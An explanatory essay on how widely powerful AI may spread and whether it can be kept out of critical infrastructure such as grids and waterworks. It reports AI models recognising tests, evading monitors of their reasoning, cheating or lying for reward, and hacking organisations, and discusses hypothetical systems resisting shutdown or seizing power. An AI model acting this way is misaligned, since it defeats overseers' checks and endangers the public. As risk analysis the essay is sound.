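# Powerful AI in critical infrastructure: how widely it will spread and whether it can be kept out

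## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy, such as power grids, waterworks, telephone networks, payment systems and parts of national defence. Computers have controlled much of it for decades, but general-purpose AI is newer. It can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, attributes this generality to training on large and varied data, which enables a model to summarise a document, generate an image or write computer code.

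The safety debate about such systems in infrastructure turns on two claims.

The spread claim is that general and powerful AI will spread so widely through the economy that any system that turns out to be dangerous will already be embedded there.

The exclusion claim is that a society could still keep powerful AI out of essential services such as power, water, communications, finance and defence.

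A dangerous system here means one that would cause catastrophic harm under some conditions, whether or not anyone knows it yet. The definition includes unrecognized dangers because testing before release may miss them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can act early on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and stay exposed in the meantime. If the spread claim is right, waiting also gives the system time to become established.

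A technology is "embedded" when it is so built into software, procedures and skills that removing it disrupts the work, which is a stronger condition than being used. Adoption is a single decision by a person or organisation to use a technology. A water company, for example, can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon. Diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in organisations and rules that this needs. It usually takes far longer than adoption, and technologies become embedded as they diffuse.

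The two claims cannot both be true at full strength. A waterworks is part of the economy, so if AI spreads to every part of the economy, it reaches the waterworks too. The exclusion claim therefore needs a boundary that holds while the rest of the economy adopts AI. Each new adopter makes that harder, because infrastructure buys its equipment, software and labour from the rest of the economy. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, note that makers of industrial control equipment increasingly put AI inside their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. An operator can therefore end up with AI on site without deciding to adopt it. Employees also bring in AI through shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval or records.

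Every essential service needs a fallback, the manual or conventional automatic method that keeps it running when the AI is off. Fallbacks are harder to maintain when a service relies deeply on AI, and one that nobody has practised for five years may not work. Sharing a model also creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. If a hundred utilities rely on one model, a defect in that model or a decision to withdraw it affects them all.

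### Capability, breadth and authority

An AI system's capability is what it can do, its breadth is how many organisations use it, and its authority is what it may do without anyone's approval. These can change independently, but people discussing "powerful AI everywhere" tend to treat them as one.

An AI system can have high authority even when its capability and breadth are very low. For example, engineers might train a small model on one waterworks' records to set the chlorine dose. The model cannot write a sentence, and no other plant uses it, but every few minutes it changes a whole town's drinking water without anyone approving the change.

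Anthropic's Mythos model was for a time in nearly the opposite position. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first judged the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were good enough, and let only a handful of organisations have it. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive biological questions. The arrangement has lasted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass a check. The public got only the guarded version, which is a real difference, but the episode still makes it hard to rely on a slow rollout for extra time, since one company's decision took a model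 of this class from a few users to potentially anyone so quickly.

An AI system's authority can lag well behind its capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system.

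An AI system's formal authority can also understate its real authority. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical power-grid operator whose AI assistant may only give advice. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired engineer with too many alarms and too little time accepts the recommendation. The assistant had no formal authority, but an adviser gains authority in practice when the people around it are too busy to question its advice.

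Exclusion limits a model's breadth and authority, but only within a chosen set of services, and it does not change the model's capability. If infrastructure operators keep a model out of every control room, it is as capable as before, and other people can still use it elsewhere.

### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Current examples include Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies increasingly run such models as AI agents, which take actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. For example, an agent can edit files, run a program, read the error message and try again.

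AI models have improved very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes measurements by METR, a nonprofit that rates models by how long a human programmer needs for the software tasks they can complete. The model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. By February 2026, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The margin of error was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

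Newer models have gone further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* reports that Anthropic had more than 1,000 agents build a working operating system in eight days. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which he worked out with Claude. The computer-checkable version has more than 17 million lines, and several independent programs accepted it, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*.

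Ordinary paid work is a harder test in some ways. The same article covers the Remote Labor Index, for which researchers collected 240 real freelance assignments and the work each client had accepted, then gave the same briefs to AI agents. Fable 5.2 met the standard on 41.25% of them, about twice the share of Claude Opus 5.5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the research group's standard for an employee.

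METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that models are strongest where a machine can check the answer and weaker where someone has to judge it. It included open-ended tasks that call for judgment, one of which required models to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

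Infrastructure has plenty of both sorts of work. Engineers can run new control software in a simulator and see whether it works correctly. Deciding whether a strange reading means a broken sensor or a contaminated reservoir is work of the other sort, and current evidence gives much less reason to trust AI with it.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Official lists of critical infrastructure differ. The United States lists sixteen sectors, which a presidential directive named in 2013 and a White House memorandum kept in 2024: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical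 entities lists eleven: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and food.

These lists are too wide to serve as the boundary of a ban. "Commercial facilities" includes hotels, shops and stadiums. "Information technology" includes software makers, and so arguably the AI companies themselves, where nobody proposes to ban AI. Defence is also a problem, because the American list covers firms that supply the military, while the European directive leaves out public bodies whose work is defence or national security.

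Exclusion means keeping a class of AI systems out of critical infrastructure, either entirely or from certain functions. The term is best understood as applying to specific functions within sectors, because a workable version of the exclusion claim has to name them. For example, setting the voltage on a transmission line is a plausible function to protect, but drafting the grid company's press releases is not, or at least not for the same reason.

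### IT, OT and the Purdue levels

Engineers distinguish between two kinds of computing in a utility. Information technology (IT) handles information such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. An organisation may lose data or money when IT fails, but an OT failure can cut off water or overheat a boiler, and people can get hurt. OT also has to respond within strict time limits, and much of it was built before anyone thought of connecting it to AI.

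The Purdue model is the usual way to describe such a site. It sorts the site's systems into levels, from the machinery up to the head office, and CISA and ASD's ACSC use it to describe where AI fits. A plant that disinfects drinking water with chlorine is a useful example.

Level 0 contains the analyser that measures how much chlorine is left in the water and the dosing pump that adds more. Level 1 holds the local controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged computer that compares the analyser's reading with a target and speeds up or slows down the pump. Level 2 has the control-room screen, where an operator can watch the process, change the target or take over by hand. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database with years of readings from every instrument.

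Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. A work-order system at level 4 can show the maintenance crew which pump to service next week. Level 5 has company-wide systems such as the head office's email.

Readings travel up the levels and commands travel down. A fault at level 5 may only delay the bills, while a bad command at level 1 changes the water within minutes. The levels limit how far a problem can spread only if the connections between them are few and well guarded. An AI tool that needs both live data from level 1 and a link to its maker's cloud creates a reason to add another connection. An AI's influence can also pass down through people. If a planner at level 4 asks a chatbot for advice and then phones the control room with it, the advice reaches level 2 without a network connection.

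### Narrow machine learning and general-purpose AI

Infrastructure operators have used some kinds of AI for many years. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A narrow machine-learning model does this for one job, such as reading a generator's sensors to warn of a failure 30 days ahead. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, these models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has copied out of the control network.

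The two differ in how predictable their behaviour is. The generator model takes a fixed set of readings and produces a forecast. A wrong forecast can be expensive, but the model cannot take actions such as sending an email. Thapa and colleagues distinguish frontier AI by its ability to adapt to its situation, reason across very different sources and use outside tools. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer can test the generator model across its working range, which is impossible for an agent that accepts any text and has access to a dozen tools.

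A ban that ignored this difference would cover far too much. CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the diagram-like programs that run on many PLCs, and some of the safety systems that shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. A ban using that definition would require plants to switch off equipment that keeps them safe. Even a ban limited to machine learning would remove forecasting tools that have little to do with the fear of losing control of a powerful system.

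A rule against only general-purpose models is better, but that category is getting harder to define. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's result that Fable 5.2, working from camera images, controlled a simulated two-arm robot better than most AI systems built specifically for robots. If general models start to outperform specialised ones at physical control, operators will have an engineering reason to want them at the lower levels, where they are now rare. AI-written code is another difficulty. Suppose an agent writes a new program for the chlorine controller, engineers test it, and the agent has no further role. No AI runs in the plant, but an AI designed part of how the plant behaves. A ban on running models would permit this. Extending the ban to AI-written software would also cover a great deal of ordinary software.

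Bounded deployment falls between a full ban and unrestricted use. It is the use of AI with deliberately limited authority, connections and possible consequences. Thapa and colleagues list the usual means: narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo the AI's actions, and points where a person must approve the next step. A frontier model that reads a copy of the historian's data and drafts a maintenance plan for an engineer to sign is an example of bounded deployment. If the same model were given a password to the PLC, its deployment would no longer be bounded, even though its capability would be unchanged.

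## Why an unsafe system might be widely deployed anyway

Hardly anyone would knowingly install a system that was going to cause a catastrophe, so if dangerous AI spreads across the economy, it will be because many people had what looked like good reasons to install it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes those reasons in detail, as part of a six-premise argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The premises about deployment also apply to smaller disasters, because a system that fell far short of taking over the world could still black out a region.

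### Why people would want such a system

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as engineering, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, using a model of how the world works. They are strategically aware, meaning that this model is accurate enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power, for example if they had more computers or if their operators tried to switch them off.

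Carlsmith calls a system misaligned when a flaw in its objectives makes it behave in ways its designers did not intend. A trading system that steals from the account it manages is misaligned, however competent it is, while one that buys the wrong shares by mistake is just bad at its job. Carlsmith is most concerned about misaligned systems gaining or keeping power in ways nobody intended, such as by breaking into other computers or preventing a shutdown.

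The argument starts with the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. Much of what people want done requires planning. Restoring a power grid after a storm, for example, means ordering hundreds of repairs and reordering them whenever a crew reports back. Software that cannot plan can help with only parts of this. Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons, since a system that advises a business or an army has to represent what each party can do to the others.

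Buyers may also end up with planning systems they did not specifically want. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If the only cheap wood is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody prefers them. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate a thousand different jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Planning ability might even arise as a by-product of training for something else.

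Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that narrow systems without strategic awareness could be good enough. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to need such awareness, and a company could build a planning process out of several narrow systems, with people doing some of the steps. People have often been wrong in saying that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task. Carlsmith writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if narrow systems did turn out to be good enough.

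Five years later, the market has mostly gone the other way, and the leading companies sell general models as agents. But the premise that general models are more useful is much weaker for some infrastructure jobs than for others. A conventional controller already sets chlorine doses well without a model of human politics, so an operator gives up very little by keeping general-purpose AI away from that pump. Operators will be most tempted to use general models for jobs like planning maintenance across a whole region.

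### Why a misaligned system can pass for a good one

Obviously unsafe products do not sell. Carlsmith argues that if house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, there would be very few house-cleaning robots. This is a serious objection to any account in which companies deploy dangerous AI on a large scale, and it rules out the crudest versions.

Testing and market pressure remove the systems that visibly misbehave. The remaining systems are either safe or misbehave only in conditions that nobody tested. Both kinds are useful and have good records, so a buyer cannot easily tell them apart. Carlsmith's premise is that unsafe systems that still look attractive to buyers will be much easier to build than safe ones.

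Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary breed of chimpanzees smarter than any human, which scientists keep in a laboratory and motivate with food and entertainment. The chimps will design vaccines and win elections for whoever rewards them, but they do not care about people and would take power if that got them more food. It would be hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. Each new use would also give them opportunities they never had in the laboratory.

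Strategic awareness makes the problem worse. If a system can achieve its objectives more easily once it is deployed, behaving well during testing serves those objectives, whatever they are. Good test results would then be weak evidence of good objectives, because a safe system and a deceptive one would produce the same results.

Good behaviour also earns a system more authority. In *Claude Mythos*, a piece about the first Mythos model, thezvi notes that a more capable model gets more complex and important work and less active supervision. Its mistakes can therefore do more damage than those of any earlier model, even if it makes fewer of them. For a utility, the risk may come long after the purchase, when managers stop checking the system because its advice has been sound for two years.

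### What one utility would decide

Even people who judge a system's safety accurately can make a decision that is bad for everyone else if most of the harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, which benefit the emitter but warm the whole world.

Suppose an electricity company can gain $5 million a year by giving an AI system control of part of its network. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of a disastrous failure, which would cost the company $500 million and cost other people $20 billion. (These figures are invented, but the structure is realistic.)

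The company's expected loss is 0.1% of $500 million, or $0.5 million a year, leaving it an expected $4.5 million ahead. The expected loss to everyone else is 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. Society as a whole, including the company, therefore has an expected net loss of $15.5 million a year. This can happen even if the company's calculations are correct and nobody who works there is reckless.

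If the company had to pay a share *s* of the outside loss, its expected yearly gain in millions of dollars would be 4.5 − 20*s*. It would decline the system only if its share were above 22.5%. At 20%, it would still go ahead and expect to gain half a million dollars a year.

A company that pays nothing for outside harm gains from the system as long as the yearly chance of failure is below 1%, but society loses from it whenever that chance is above about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,100. The company's interest therefore conflicts with the public's at any yearly chance of failure between those two figures.

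Nobody knows the true failure rate of a new AI system in a control room. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike most forecasts that policymakers see, are not based on a validated model or method. The essay is about human extinction, but control-room failure rates are hard to estimate for a similar reason, since there is no long record of failures to count. Experience would also be slow to correct a wrong estimate. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, the company has a 99% chance of getting through its first decade without one, and it could naturally take that decade as proof that the system was safe.

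Liability would make the company that decides to deploy the system bear some of the loss it causes to others, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Here, 22.5% of the outside loss is $4.5 billion. If the whole business is worth $3 billion, its expected loss is at most $3 million a year, and the system is still profitable.

Compulsory insurance would, in principle, get around the bankruptcy problem. An insurer that covered the full $20 billion and knew the true risk would have to charge at least $20 million a year, four times what the system brings in, so the company would reject the system. But the insurer has no failure record from which to estimate the risk. If it guessed that the yearly chance of failure was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would charge about $2 million, and the company would buy the policy and switch the system on.

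Concern for reputation also discourages firms from deploying unsafe systems. Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, cost the manufacturer an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The risk of such losses gives firms a strong reason to avoid known dangers, which weakens the premise that deploying unsafe systems is profitable. It is much less of a deterrent when a firm has failed to notice a danger or has persuaded itself that the danger is small. Boeing put the 737 MAX into service despite having strong financial reasons to avoid the crashes.

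### How competition changes the sums

The electricity company discussed so far has no rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that competitors can push each other into deploying unsafe AI even though this is in nobody's interest. It treats competition as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI, alongside malicious use, accidents within organisations and AI systems that escape control. In the paper's account, armies come under pressure to build autonomous weapons and automate cyberwarfare, to the point where an accident can escalate before any human can step in. Companies come under pressure to replace workers and put profit ahead of safety, which may create an economy that depends on AI systems.

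Carlsmith describes how competition builds pressure to cut safety work. A company that would spend an extra six months on safety if its lead were secure may spend only two if a rival is close behind. The rival notices and cuts its own testing, and the first company must then take still more risk or drop out.

Suppose that the electricity company in the example would also lose $3 million a year in business to competitors that had accepted the system if it refused. Accepting would then leave it $7.5 million a year better off than refusing, so it would accept unless it had to bear more than 37.5% of the outside loss. Liability just strict enough to deter a monopoly would now be too weak, although the system is as dangerous as before.

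Competitive pressure to adopt AI varies a great deal across essential services. A town's water company usually has no competitor, so its customers cannot switch to a supplier with better technology. It may still have a reason to automate if it is short of money and staff. Banks, telephone companies and electricity generators often do have rivals. Defence is the hardest case, since an army that holds back from using AI may lose a war.

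Competition does not always lower safety standards. Carlsmith points out that pharmaceutical companies compete fiercely to be first without a general collapse in drug safety. This is probably because regulation, liability and the market together keep the minimum standard high enough. Whether legal duties do the same for AI in infrastructure depends on what they require. The pharmaceutical example does not show that AI already has comparable safeguards. Drugs also have the advantage that their effects on patients in a trial are a fairly good guide to their effects on later patients.

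### Thirty operators and one test

One cautious operator cannot stop others from deploying an unsafe system. Carlsmith expects the number of organisations able to deploy powerful systems to grow over time, and their beliefs, incentives and tolerance for risk to vary more as it does. Some will be overconfident, and some will have more to gain from deployment.

Suppose 30 operators each assess the same unsafe system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 refuse it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chance that at least one accepts it is therefore about 96%, even though each operator is usually right.

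Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about research groups. If many groups have access to something dangerous and only one believes the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks, that group decides the outcome for everybody. This applies to utilities only to the extent that harm spreads between them. A bad decision at an isolated waterworks endangers one town, but a bad decision by one company on a shared power grid can affect neighbouring companies, however careful they are.

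The 96% figure depends on operators making their mistakes independently, and in practice they would not. Few utilities can test a frontier model themselves, so they would rely on the developer's own safety report or on the same outside evaluator. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that the companies that build the models still do much of the testing themselves. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic also warned that results can change with details as small as the order of the answer options.

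Suppose all 30 operators follow one evaluation, which has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the system. The chance that at least one operator accepts it falls from 96% with independent evaluations to 10%, but if one accepts it, all 30 do. The average number of wrong acceptances is three in both cases. Independent errors almost always lead to some wrong acceptances, whereas a shared evaluation usually results in no harm but occasionally in failure everywhere at once.

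Reality probably lies between these extremes. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of error overall, with a 5% chance that a shared flaw misleads everyone and the rest coming from independent mistakes. The chance that at least one operator accepts the unsafe system is then about 81%, and the chance that they all do is 5%. For an electricity grid, the second outcome is more frightening, because the neighbouring companies that could help when one fails would all have the same faulty system.

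### Would the danger show before deployment?

A good enough evaluation would remove most of these problems, because a utility would rarely install a system it knew was dangerous. METR's examination of Anthropic's own case for the safety of its models is the best public test of how good evaluations are.

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, though not fully negligible. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological risks that the company had not noticed earlier. The misalignment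 rating depends on a chain of separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that monitoring would probably stop some kinds of harm.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

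They were much less satisfied with the report as evidence. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it is too weak to do catastrophic damage, that reassurance weakens as models improve, and they have been improving quickly. A utility that read only the word "low" would miss this distinction. It would also be relying on an assessment of a slightly different risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm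 through outside customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through use inside the company, and it does not assess a model connected to a utility's turbines.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A later assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access still depends on company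 policy, so reviewers are far less independent than bank examiners.

OpenAI's results give a more direct reason to doubt that tests would reveal the danger. In its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, published these findings and released the model. It deserves credit for the candour, but the release is also close to what Carlsmith predicted, since evidence that the tests were becoming less reliable did not outweigh the appeal of a very useful system.

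In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, explains why better training may not fix this. He argues that current methods reward high scores, and that models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more subtly. A fall in detected problems could then mean that the models have improved or that the problems have become harder to find.

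### Warning incidents

The best reply to these arguments is that a misaligned system would probably reveal itself in a smaller incident first. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI attributed a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. Meta and Google reported similar intrusions in August and September.

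These incidents weaken the premise that dangerous behaviour stays hidden until after deployment. Most came to light during or after testing, when the systems were still largely under their developers' control. They also had consequences. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its own researchers had raised. Two days later a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where Chris Painter testified for METR (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

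Warnings about unsafe systems can come late. Anthropic identified its three cases only after going back through 141,000 evaluation runs. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but the public didn't hear about it until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Four months would be a long time if a faulty system were already running in several hundred utilities. Slow adoption would help, because warnings are most useful before most organisations have built the technology into their work.

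Carlsmith also doubts that warnings would be enough, because people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that someone would detect. More capable systems would be better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, so warnings might become rarer as the danger grew. It would then be hard to tell whether a year with few warnings meant that systems were safer or that they were better at avoiding detection.

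The sceptical essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. It argues that new risks are usually more like old ones, and workable remedies more available, than people admit. If that is right, ordinary security measures would reduce the risk considerably, and Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones would be much weaker. But an operator who skipped those measures would still be exposed, because software can disable a pumping station without having any intentions. The essay accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

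### Developers who hold back

The strongest counterargument is that utilities can install only what developers release. If a company withholds a dangerous model, all 30 operators in the earlier example are protected from it, even if their judgement is poor.

Anthropic delayed the public release of a Mythos-class model until June 2026, four months after it first had such models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the wait used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The company could also have made more money by releasing the model to everyone straight away.

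In November Anthropic went further. Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

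The six-week pause in pretraining is evidence against the premise that competition forces every developer to go as fast as it can. But Amodei thinks there is little room to slow down. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

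This kind of restraint is also voluntary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's current safety policy as a nonbinding plan that the company can change at any time. There is less reason for confidence outside Anthropic. David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest this autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also by thezvi, quotes his judgement that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough.

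The same arithmetic applies to developers, although there are far fewer of them. If five companies could each build the same dangerous model, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one did so would be about 41%. That is much lower than 96%, which is a good reason to focus on these few companies before the thousands of utilities. But the chance of failure is still large, and if a company did release the model, operators would have to rely on their own judgement.

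Anthropic's two decisions also apply only to future models. As Rojas notes, the training delay does not affect the availability of current models, so a water company can start building its maintenance planning around Claude Fable 5.2 today.

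## How widely AI is used, and how fast it reaches safety-critical work

A water company can start using a frontier model today, but organisations often take years to adopt technology that is already on sale. The best-known case for expecting AI to spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but took decades to do it. They expect AI to do the same, and to spread most slowly in work where mistakes would do the most harm.

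If they are right, essential services have much more time to decide what AI to let in than the spread claim implies. Separating how widely AI is used (its breadth) from how much of an organisation's work depends on it (its depth) helps to check this. Breadth can grow quickly while depth hardly changes, and a technology becomes embedded only through depth.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns methods into products, such as a tool that plans repairs. Businesses then choose the product (adoption) and slowly reorganise their work around it (diffusion).

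The essay describes a speed limit at each stage. Invention slows when computing power is scarce or expensive, and when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks. This limit now looks the least convincing, given how much models have improved since the essay appeared. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. Claude's recent break-ins at three organisations are some evidence against that premise, since they happened during evaluations.

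Innovation is slow because a system that can do a task may not do it dependably. Developers close this "capability-reliability gap" by learning from real use, which takes a long time when errors have serious consequences. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn separately how each industry, and sometimes each company, works. Systems that recommend posts on social media use fairly general machine-learning models, but they still need about a million lines of ordinary code around them.

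Adoption depends on people changing their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in August 2024. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison makes AI's spread look more impressive than it is, because computers were expensive and people can try a chatbot for free.

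Their main example of diffusion is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Electricity is a good analogy for AI's economic benefits but a weaker one for its dangers. Bad wiring could burn down a factory in its first week, whether or not the owner had worked out how to make money from electricity.

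### Evidence from hospitals, courts and cars

Narayanan and Kapoor have more direct evidence on high-stakes work. In earlier research, they compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is likely to suffer maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, with a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

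They attribute much of this lag to safety. An expert can inspect a formula with ten inputs, but it is very hard to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will run. Their example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic, which makes hospital record software, validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

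The cause was a subtle mistake in choosing the model's inputs, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the historical data, the model was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had already spotted the problem. A hospital doesn't yet have that information when it needs an early warning.

The sepsis case also counts against the theory. Hospitals were already using the tool on patients when it failed, so caution had not kept it out. Epic could offer it to customers who already ran its software, and the good test results gave them little reason to refuse. The case shows that complex models are hard to validate, but not that organisations wait for proper validation before using them.

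Self-driving cars fit the theory better. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. The companies that hurried also did worse. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

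Regulation caused some of that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Sometimes the rules arrive late, as when new curbs on trading followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading seems to have contributed to the crash.

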